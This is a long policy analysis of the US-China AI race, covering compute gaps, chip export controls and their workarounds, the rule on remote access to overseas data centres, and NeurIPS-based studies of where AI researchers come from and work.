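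The heads of Chinese labs have been fairly open about their shortage of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result. He attributed half of that disadvantage to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, as warning that the gap with the United States may be "actually widening".

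These people have a motive to blame chips, since a shortage is a more comfortable explanation for being behind than poor research. But they also have a reason to keep quiet, because complaining in public shows Washington that its controls are working. Their remarks seem good evidence that chips are a constraint, but weaker evidence that chips are the only one. Liang's fourfold estimate suggests there was also a gap in methods, at least in 2024.

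### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's doubts about labs with a tenth of the compute depend on whether any saving helps those labs more than their richer rivals. If everyone adopts a method that halves the cost of training, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. To narrow it, poorer labs need savings that richer labs can't get or don't bother to look for.

Poorer labs could plausibly find new methods that rich labs miss, because a failed giant training run is very expensive and rich labs may stick to methods they know. But Epoch AI thinks rich labs more likely have the advantage, partly because testing new methods takes so much compute. Some inventions, including the Transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger models, so rich labs gained more from adopting the Transformer than poor labs did.

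Rich labs can also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living. This argument is about talent, and it would apply to any rich company, whether or not it had spent its money on chips.

Epoch AI is more hopeful about distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. It guesses that this could narrow the gap several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Overall, it concludes that compute matters most in determining who can compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough as big as reasoning models could change that.

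### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first, o1. DeepSeek's report on R1 gives scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 perhaps ten times as many.

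If those figures are right, DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI with a tenth of the training compute. R1's later release explains little of the gap. At the rate of shared progress in Mertens and colleagues' data, four months accounts for about a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of more than six. But the o1 figure is a guess, which assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training for reasoning took relatively little compute. Both figures also leave out experiments, and DeepSeek could skip some of those because o1 had already shown that the approach worked. R1 is strong evidence that a lab can come close to a particular frontier model with far less training compute, but it doesn't show that the lab could have got there first.

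### From a tenfold gap to a lag of months

A tenfold shortage sounds crippling, yet the lag is only a matter of months. Part of the reason is that a fixed ratio in compute is worth less time when compute is growing quickly. If effective compute (chips and algorithmic efficiency together) grows by a factor of g each year on both sides, and the leader has G times as much, then

lag in months = 12 × ln G / ln g

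Mertens and colleagues' 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, spread over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of their first and last periods, is about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute also grows fourfold a year in both countries, the combined yearly growth factor, g, is about 14. A tenfold gap in compute then corresponds to a lead of between ten and eleven months.

Chinese models have actually trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and by about four months if the figures for open-weight models in 2026 are a fair guide. With g at 14, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of 4.7 to 1, and a four-month lag to 2.4 to 1. So Chinese labs seem to perform as if they had two to four times the compute they have. The several-fold saving that Epoch AI expects from distillation would roughly explain this. Efficient methods could explain it too. Chinese labs could also be putting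 a larger share of their chips into training, though Lin's complaint suggests they aren't.

The calculation is rough. The whole 7.5-fold gain in shared progress appears by the middle period of the study, which suggests that the yearly rate isn't well measured. But a tenfold gap would produce a seven-month lag by itself only if effective compute grew about 52-fold a year, which seems too fast.

It is also unclear how much of the lead the chips themselves produced. Wang describes a cycle in which American labs earn more revenue and use it to hire many of the world's best engineers, while their greater compute attracts more engineers, including many from China. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A simple comparison of the two countries would attribute the effects of this additional revenue and talent to compute.

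Mertens and colleagues' method deals with part of this problem. Each of the ten major developers has its own term in the equation, so for them β reflects comparisons between larger and smaller models by the same company, often with similar staff and methods. These developers account for only 122 of the 809 models, but for those models alone β is 0.89, a little higher than in the full data. This makes it likely that extra training compute itself improves a model. But these comparisons can't show how a company got its methods, or whether the same compute would have helped a weaker team as much.

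Changes over time may give a better test. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall compute gap between the countries had not changed much, and that this was why the capability gap hadn't either. Since then, the American share of new compute has turned out to be rising. Installing new chips takes months, and developing a model on them takes months more, so if compute matters as much as Epoch AI thinks, China's lag should start to lengthen in 2027.

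## How export controls act on computing power and on people

China's shortage of chips is partly the result of American policy. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge may go to foreign buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and decides on licences. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the first round of controls a landmark in relations between the two countries.

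### Which chips, which tools and which buyers

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and who owns the buyer. For chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. Exporters need a licence to send China any AI chip with a TPP of 4,800 or above. They also need one for some weaker chips that are powerful for their size, because otherwise a supplier could sell several small chips in place of one large one.

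The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Exporters need a licence to send chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of these places, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rules by having chips delivered to another country. American law also covers foreign-made products that depend on American technology or software, including practically every advanced AI chip.

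Other controls limit what China can make for itself. The 2022 rules restricted equipment for making processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and below (smaller numbers mean denser circuits). In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. But some essential chip-making machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that the bureau offered exemptions to such countries if they adopted matching controls.

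### From a refused licence to a weaker model

A lab that is refused new chips keeps the ones it has, but falls behind as its rivals install newer ones. The table shows the estimated time 10,000 chips of each kind would take to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's, if they ran at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Days to train |
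|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 185 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 391 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 58 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 26 |

A lab with only H20s could catch up with a rival that has H200s by using 6.7 times as many chips, but it would need more electricity and buildings, and it would have to keep far more chips working together.

Training also competes with serving customers for computing power. A company that turns away paying customers loses revenue, so it may cut experiments first, as Alibaba's Lin Junyang suggested when he complained about how much of his team's compute went to customers. If researchers and experiments are complements, a lab in this position can't make up for lost experiments by hiring more researchers.

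To generate text for users, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads memory twice as fast as the A100 despite having less than half its arithmetic performance (TPP). A limit on arithmetic alone therefore restricts training much more than serving users.

### From October 2022 to the H200

The October 2022 rules covered only chips that reached both a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but were otherwise almost the same as its best products. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults the Bureau of Industry and Security for overemphasizing link speed and underestimating how far a lab could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

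In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link-speed test, as Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* describes, and the A800 and H800 came under control. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for that chip too. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. By August the administration had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

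Allowing sales of the H200 was a larger concession, because the chip has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Until then the bureau had applied a presumption of denial, refusing an application unless there was a strong reason to grant it. It now judges each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples.

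The change applies only to shipments from the United States to buyers inside China or Macau. A Chinese company can therefore get H200s more easily for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia, where the presumption of denial remains.

American companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

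If all of these were H200s and all arrived, they would add between 30% and 55% to the compute China probably had at the end of 2025. At the growth rates used earlier to convert compute into time, this would shorten China's lag by one to two months.

But most of the approved chips don't seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported in mid-May that about ten Chinese companies had approval but no chips. AlgeriaTech cites a delivery rate of roughly 13% of the permitted amount but warns that nobody can fully reconcile the public figures.

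The Chinese government caused much of the delay. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* relays a Reuters report that officials told customs agents to stop H200s at the border and told companies to buy them only when absolutely necessary. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports* suggests that the government was weighing its companies' need for good chips against its wish to make them buy Chinese ones.

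### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Smuggling is probably China's largest illegal source of compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that it supplied about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also alleges that some of Nvidia's licence requests relied on possible smuggling fronts.

Renting chips was easier and legal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented time on Nvidia A100 chips through third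 parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), it built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold computing time on them to Chinese technology giants. US authorities also suspect it of sending chips into China. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If each chip cost about $40,000, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, nearly half as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

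There seems to be no good public estimate of total rented compute, and adding Megaspeed's chips to the smuggling figure could count some of them twice. But rented compute may help explain why Chinese labs perform as if they had two to four times as much compute as there is inside China. Customs records list a chip under the country it is shipped to, so a chip in Malaysia doesn't appear in China's total even if a lab in Beijing uses it.

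The authorities moved slowly against Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's public statement alleges no wrongdoing by Nvidia.

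China can also make its own chips, but Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out to stop the renting with an interim final rule, a type of regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) puts a condition on the chips rather than declaring computing time to be an export. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that the centre will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. An operator that takes on such customers later needs a licence at that point.

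"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would take about five months on 760 H200s, and one the size of GPT-4's would take more than two years. The limit therefore allows small experiments but not training a frontier model in a reasonable time.

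Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't divide a large cluster just on paper. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be awkward for one large training run but adequate for many separate experiments. Commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are also exempt. Inspectors may find it hard to tell from outside whether a cluster is being used to recommend videos or train a language model.

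The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the places where advanced chips need a licence, because buyers there might pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions. A separate change makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made by foreign manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC.

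Under its own text, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was to be published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Morrison Foerster confirm that it was published that day. ABC News, carrying an Associated Press story, and TechSpot both said that the rule applied immediately after the announcement on 16 November. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

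The Commerce Department may not enforce the rule enthusiastically. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot, takes this as proof that Commerce resisted until the White House forced it to act.

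The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill had not become law as of November. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the act would let the bureau regulate remote use directly.

### Controls that fall on people

Knowledge can also leave the country through people. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign national there, US law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A chip design company in California may need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can open certain files, just as it would to email them to Shanghai. The rule goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in China but has since become a Canadian citizen counts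 as Canadian. US permanent residents (green card holders) are exempt. The rules do not cover published material or most open university research.

These controls barely affect most AI research. They apply to technology on the control list, which includes some chip designs and manufacturing methods but not ordinary methods for training a language model. The bureau exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirements for advanced chips in October 2022, although older requirements for chip technology still applied. A Chinese researcher with the right visa can usually work on a frontier model in San Francisco without an export licence.

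The bureau was much stricter about Americans who help to make chips in China. Since October 2022, US citizens, green-card holders and American companies have needed a licence to support production at Chinese plants that make advanced chips, even if they use no American product. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 US citizens among the senior executives of 16 Chinese chip companies that month, who had to choose between keeping their jobs and protecting their legal position at home.

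The rule was meant to deprive those plants of tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people carry with them. An engineer who has spent years adjusting an etching machine may know how to rescue a bad batch of chips when the manual doesn't help. It is hard to say how much the rule achieved by itself, because the equipment ban came at the same time. CSIS reports that one Chinese company told investors its operations had stalled and blamed missing "bottleneck equipment" rather than missing staff. Chinese plants can also hire Taiwanese, Korean or Japanese engineers, whom the American rule doesn't cover.

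### Controls on finished models

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control model weights as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced new licensing rules for chips and controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce these rules, and in November 2026 it issued a rule that removed the entry for weights.

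The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order had called only for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that a licensing system now exists in practice.

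Using export controls in this way seems hard to reconcile with the bureau's older position that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it has not received an export. It also harms the leading country more than a chip ban does. Refusing to sell a chip to Alibaba leaves American labs with as many chips as before, and perhaps more. Withdrawing a model takes it away from American customers too, and deprives the developer of revenue it needs to pay for the next one. A Chinese lab loses only the chance to use the model or train on its outputs. A nineteen-day withdrawal matters little when the lag is several months, but a long one could cost the developer a lot.

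### Whether controls protect the lead or speed up China

The behaviour of Chinese companies is good evidence that the chip controls hold them back. The companies pay smugglers, rent machines in other countries and would apparently buy far more American chips than the bureau has approved. They would hardly do this if Huawei could supply equally good chips in the same quantities. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that H200 sales help China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

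Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, made the opposite case, arguing that American companies hold back their Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad, so a ban gives those rivals a protected market. There is some evidence that China can make progress under the controls. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well past the 14-to-16-nanometre limit that the controls were supposed to enforce. DeepSeek's methods for using less computing power are another example, although its engineers might have looked for savings anyway.

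The controls on tools and memory make it harder for Huawei to produce chips, and it can't make enough for the customers it already has. For now, it would probably sell about as many if Nvidia were competing freely. But the ban on Nvidia's chips may let Huawei charge higher prices and put the profits into new factories.

Beijing's reaction to the H200 also weakens Huang's argument. China had been subsidising its chip industry on a large scale since 2014, eight years before the first of these controls, and when Washington offered better chips in 2026, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. Perhaps the controls had convinced the officials that American supplies were unreliable, in which case selling more chips won't undo the damage, or perhaps they would have protected Huawei anyway. In either case, Washington can't do much to slow China's chip industry by selling it Nvidia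 chips.

If export controls push Chinese labs to become more efficient, American labs may benefit too, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods. Such efficiency gains threaten the American lead mainly when Chinese labs keep the methods behind them secret.

The lag can't settle the dispute because Epoch AI's measurements begin in 2023, after the first controls, and so can't be compared with an earlier period. A steady lag of several months could mean that the controls have failed to increase it or that they have kept it from shrinking.

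On balance, the controls probably preserve some of the American lead, and the restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory may matter more in the long run than the better-known ban on chips. The controls seem more likely to backfire in the 2030s than now. If Chinese companies learn to replace the foreign tools and memory, the United States will have lost a large customer and its means of pressure. They don't appear close to doing so, since Huawei still depends on foreign memory.

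## Where AI researchers train and work

Customs records show roughly where AI chips go, but nobody keeps an equivalent record for AI researchers. To judge which country has the best researchers, analysts usually look at who publishes at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's most prestigious annual meetings, which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers.

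### How the NeurIPS studies work

The analysts look up where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and works now. They count the country of the first degree as the author's country of origin. The retention rate is the share of researchers from a country who work there.

MacroPolo (2019), a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, first tried the method on papers from 2018. It then published a Global AI Talent Tracker for the 2019 conference, with a sample that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts at 675 researchers, and covered the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

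NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of them from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own details. AI tools processed the data and people checked the results.

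The first degree is only a rough guide to where someone comes from. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), describes He Kaiming, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and now teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Judged by his first degree, he is a researcher of Chinese origin who works in the United States. Fei-Fei Li, another well-known AI scientist, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so she would count as American.

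Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and then returned to China. Anyone with a Chinese first degree who did the same would count as retained, despite having left.

### From 2019 to 2025

The table joins MacroPolo's results for 2019, as The Economist charts them, to the Carnegie Endowment's figures for 2022 and 2025.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
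|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors with a first degree from the US | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| China's retention rate | about a third | 57% | 69% |

In six years the United States went from having five times as many of these researchers as China to having fewer. But the conference has grown fast, so a country's share can shrink even as its number of researchers grows. If the number of authors grew at the same rate as the number of papers between 2022 and 2025, the American group grew by about 60% while the Chinese group more than tripled.

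The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) projects that China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. That would require a large shift. It could happen, for example, if 65% of the world's authors came from China, 80% of them stayed there, and the American share of the workforce fell to 26%.

The shift hasn't yet put China ahead in frontier models. Perhaps new researchers take years to make a difference, or perhaps the people who write conference papers don't build the best models. China's advantage in researchers may also be too small to matter next to the roughly tenfold gap in compute. In the production function from earlier, with σ at 1 and compute weighted at two-thirds, China's 19% advantage in researchers would raise its research effort by only 6%.

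### Home-grown and foreign-trained researchers

Almost all AI researchers working in China took their first degree there. Authors with a Chinese first degree make up 57% of the sample, and 69% of them work in China. They therefore account for 39% of all authors, while everyone working in China accounts for 41%. *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, gives the counts behind these percentages. Of the 4,174 authors working in China, only 118 took their first degree elsewhere.

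The United States retains 89% of its graduates, the highest rate of any country in the study, but they make up only 13% of the authors. Those who stayed account for about 12% of the sample, while 34% of the sample works in the United States. Roughly two-thirds of the authors working there (2,300 of 3,514) therefore took their first degree abroad. About 1,250 took it in China, slightly more than the 1,214 who took it in the United States.

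China's lead in first degrees probably owes a lot to the size of its universities. 凤凰网, relaying a Washington Post article, reports that China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, against 500,000 in the United States. People who graduated that year were about the right age to be finishing a doctorate by the 2025 conference. The Economist found that Tsinghua produced 4% of the 2025 authors, while MIT, the leading American source, produced 1%.

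China's share of the workforce has grown since 2022 because more authors are of Chinese origin and China retains a higher proportion of them. The increase in authors of Chinese origin would have added about six points if retention had stayed at its 2022 rate of 57%, and better retention would have added about as much if the share of Chinese origin had stayed at 46%. The remaining point or so comes from the two changes combined, since higher retention adds more when there are more people to retain.

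The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that the share of authors working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. Chinese-origin researchers in the United States declined from 14.7% to 12.2% of all authors, which accounts for only about a fifth of that fall. If American retention was about the same in 2022 as in 2025, nearly half of the fall comes from the shrinking share of authors with American first degrees, and the rest comes from other countries' graduates. So even if Chinese researchers had kept moving to the United States at the old rate, the American share would still have fallen considerably.

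Researchers tend to settle where they take their doctorates, as MIT Technology Review (2024) noted of the 2022 data. Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas* sorts 10,969 researchers by doctorate year, also using OpenReview profiles. In it, 79% of those with Chinese doctorates are in China today, compared with 69% of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees. The yearly cohorts grew almost eightfold between 2015 and 2023.

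The *Atlas* also finds that researchers who return to China tend to do so after seven to ten years. If so, many Chinese researchers who recently finished doctorates in America haven't reached the point when earlier cohorts went home, and today's figures may overstate how many will stay.

### The 30-to-1 ratio and net flows

The Carnegie Endowment reports a "balance of talent flows" of 30 to 1 between the United States and China, meaning that the United States has 30 researchers of Chinese origin for every researcher of American origin in China. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) garbles this ratio by describing one researcher moving "from the United States to China" for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, which sounds like a count of Chinese researchers returning home. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI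 researchers* (2026) refers to an "opposite journey", which is closer but easy to misread in the same way.

Chinese researchers return home far more often than the 30-to-1 ratio suggests. According to The Economist, 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees were back in China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. The ratio excludes these returnees because they aren't of American origin.

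The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but the change since then deserves little weight. Judging by the counts, the 2022 sample had only about ten researchers of American origin in China, so a few more or fewer would have changed the ratio a lot. The 2025 sample has about 40, and some of them may be Chinese citizens who went to college in America.

The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States fell from 32% to 21%. IANS also gets this finding wrong, reporting that the share increased. The Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the United States did rise, by four percentage points. Both can be true because China now produces many more researchers than before.

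A country's net flow is the number of researchers it has gained from abroad minus the number of its own who work elsewhere. The United States gained 2,300 and lost 155, for a net gain of 2,145. China gained 118 and lost 1,847, for a net loss of 1,729. These figures compare where researchers earned their first degree with where they work now, so a professor who left Beijing in 1995 counts the same as a student who left last year. They do not measure movements during 2025, although the Carnegie Endowment's wording could give that impression. They also cover only the 10,280 people in the sample. If the sample is representative, the totals for all authors would be about two and a half times as large.

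Every researcher who moves to one country leaves another, so net flows across all countries sum to zero. The rest of the world therefore had a net loss of 416 researchers.

### Europe, India, South Korea and Singapore

Outside the two leaders, no country or region has more than 7% of the authors. Europe has 6.9%, not counting Britain, which has 3.0%. Ma and Yang find that Europe has become slightly more attractive as a place to work since 2022, but its share of first degrees fell from 7.2% to 6.4% and it retains only 60% of its graduates. ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford dropped out of the study's ranking of top institutions. If the study defines Europe the same way in both lists, more of these researchers work there than trained there, so arrivals slightly outnumber departures.

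South Korea retains 77% of its researchers, more than any country except the United States. Its share of first degrees rose from 4.8% to 5.7%, and KAIST, its leading science university, climbed from fifteenth to third in the ranking of institutions. South Korea is still a net exporter of researchers, by about 100 people in the sample.

Singapore has 271 of the authors, or 2.6%, with a population of about six million. Per person, it has more than four times as many as the United States. Both of its main universities entered the top twenty, the National University of Singapore at thirteenth and Nanyang Technological University at sixteenth.

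India's share of first degrees fell from 6.2% to 4.0% between 2019 and 2022, but the conference more than doubled in size over those years, so the smaller share isn't evidence of a smaller research community. The share of Indian researchers who work in the United States also fell. According to MacroPolo, nearly all researchers of Indian origin worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth had stayed in India.

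### Doubts about the method

Ma and Yang call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of AI research, but more than 25,000 people is a large group to call elite. Someone who ran one minor experiment counts as much as the person who had the idea. The Economist counted lead authors and found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States. China's 19% advantage is the same as in the Carnegie sample, so minor co-authors don't explain it.

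Among roughly the top 2% of researchers in MacroPolo's 2022 data, the United States was still narrowly ahead of China as a country of origin, by 28% to 26%.

The Carnegie sample leaves out the 60% of authors whose records were incomplete. These authors may differ from those in the sample, since students looking for jobs probably fill in their online profiles more carefully than established scientists do. But the United States would need to be more than four percentage points ahead among the omitted authors to cancel China's lead.

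Some evidence points against that. The Economist randomly sampled 600 of the 2025 papers and traced almost 4,000 authors using AI and manual searches. It found that 37% worked in China and 32% in the United States, a gap of five percentage points, compared with six in Carnegie's data. It put China's retention rate at 68%, close to Carnegie's 69%.

The two studies agree less on first degrees, with The Economist finding 51% from China and Carnegie 57%. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since even a sample of 600 unrelated people would have a margin of error of only about four points. The Economist's figures for the United States are also lower, at 12% for first degrees and 32% for workplace. Carnegie dropped authors whose country it couldn't identify. The Economist may have kept them in its total, which would lower every country's share.

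Counting students as workers is a bigger problem when trying to locate the skilled workforce. A doctoral student at Peking University counts as working in China and one at Stanford as working in the United States, even if neither has chosen a career yet. The Economist cites figures from Digital Science, a research-data company, showing that students make up 47% of AI researchers in China and about 30% in the West. If those proportions held among the Carnegie authors, about 2,200 non-students would work in China and about 2,500 in the United States. This calculation is rough because the student figures describe a different population, but it suggests that China's lead could consist entirely of students. Many of those students will be experienced researchers within a few years.

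The method also misses people who don't publish. The Economist points out that America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, while Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Both raise China's share. In 2022 Google had more authors than any other institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Peking and Tsinghua universities held the first two places, and Google, in seventh, was the only company in the top ten. The companies have probably been publishing less, and universities have submitted many more papers. Google is unlikely to have lost enough talent in three years to explain its fall.

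Scaled up to all 25,677 authors, China's lead is about 1,650 people. The big American labs could plausibly employ that many researchers of similar quality who had no paper at the conference. Chinese companies have unpublished researchers too, but they often release open-weight models with technical reports, which suggests that they withhold less of their research. China is probably ahead among researchers who publish, but the two countries may be about level when unpublished researchers of the same quality are included.

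The 2022 figures also vary between sources. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a reprint from The New York Times, gives MacroPolo's figure for American first degrees as about 18%, while Carnegie uses 19.8%. Such differences matter little for the overall trend, but more for measuring America's reliance on Chinese researchers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, while Carnegie's counts imply about 32%. The 2025 figure is 36%, which is a rise of about four points from Carnegie's figure or a fall of two from KrASIA's. It seems safest to say that the share has stayed at about a third or a little more.

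None of these studies can yet show much about the effects of recent policy, because most of the 2025 authors chose where to study several years earlier, before the latest American visa restrictions and cuts to research funding.

### Counting all AI researchers

Digital Science counts a much wider group than the authors at one conference. Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, explains that the company draws its counts from Dimensions, its own database of research publications. 凤凰网 reports the latest figures as 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. The Economist, also using Digital Science data, writes that China has more AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined.

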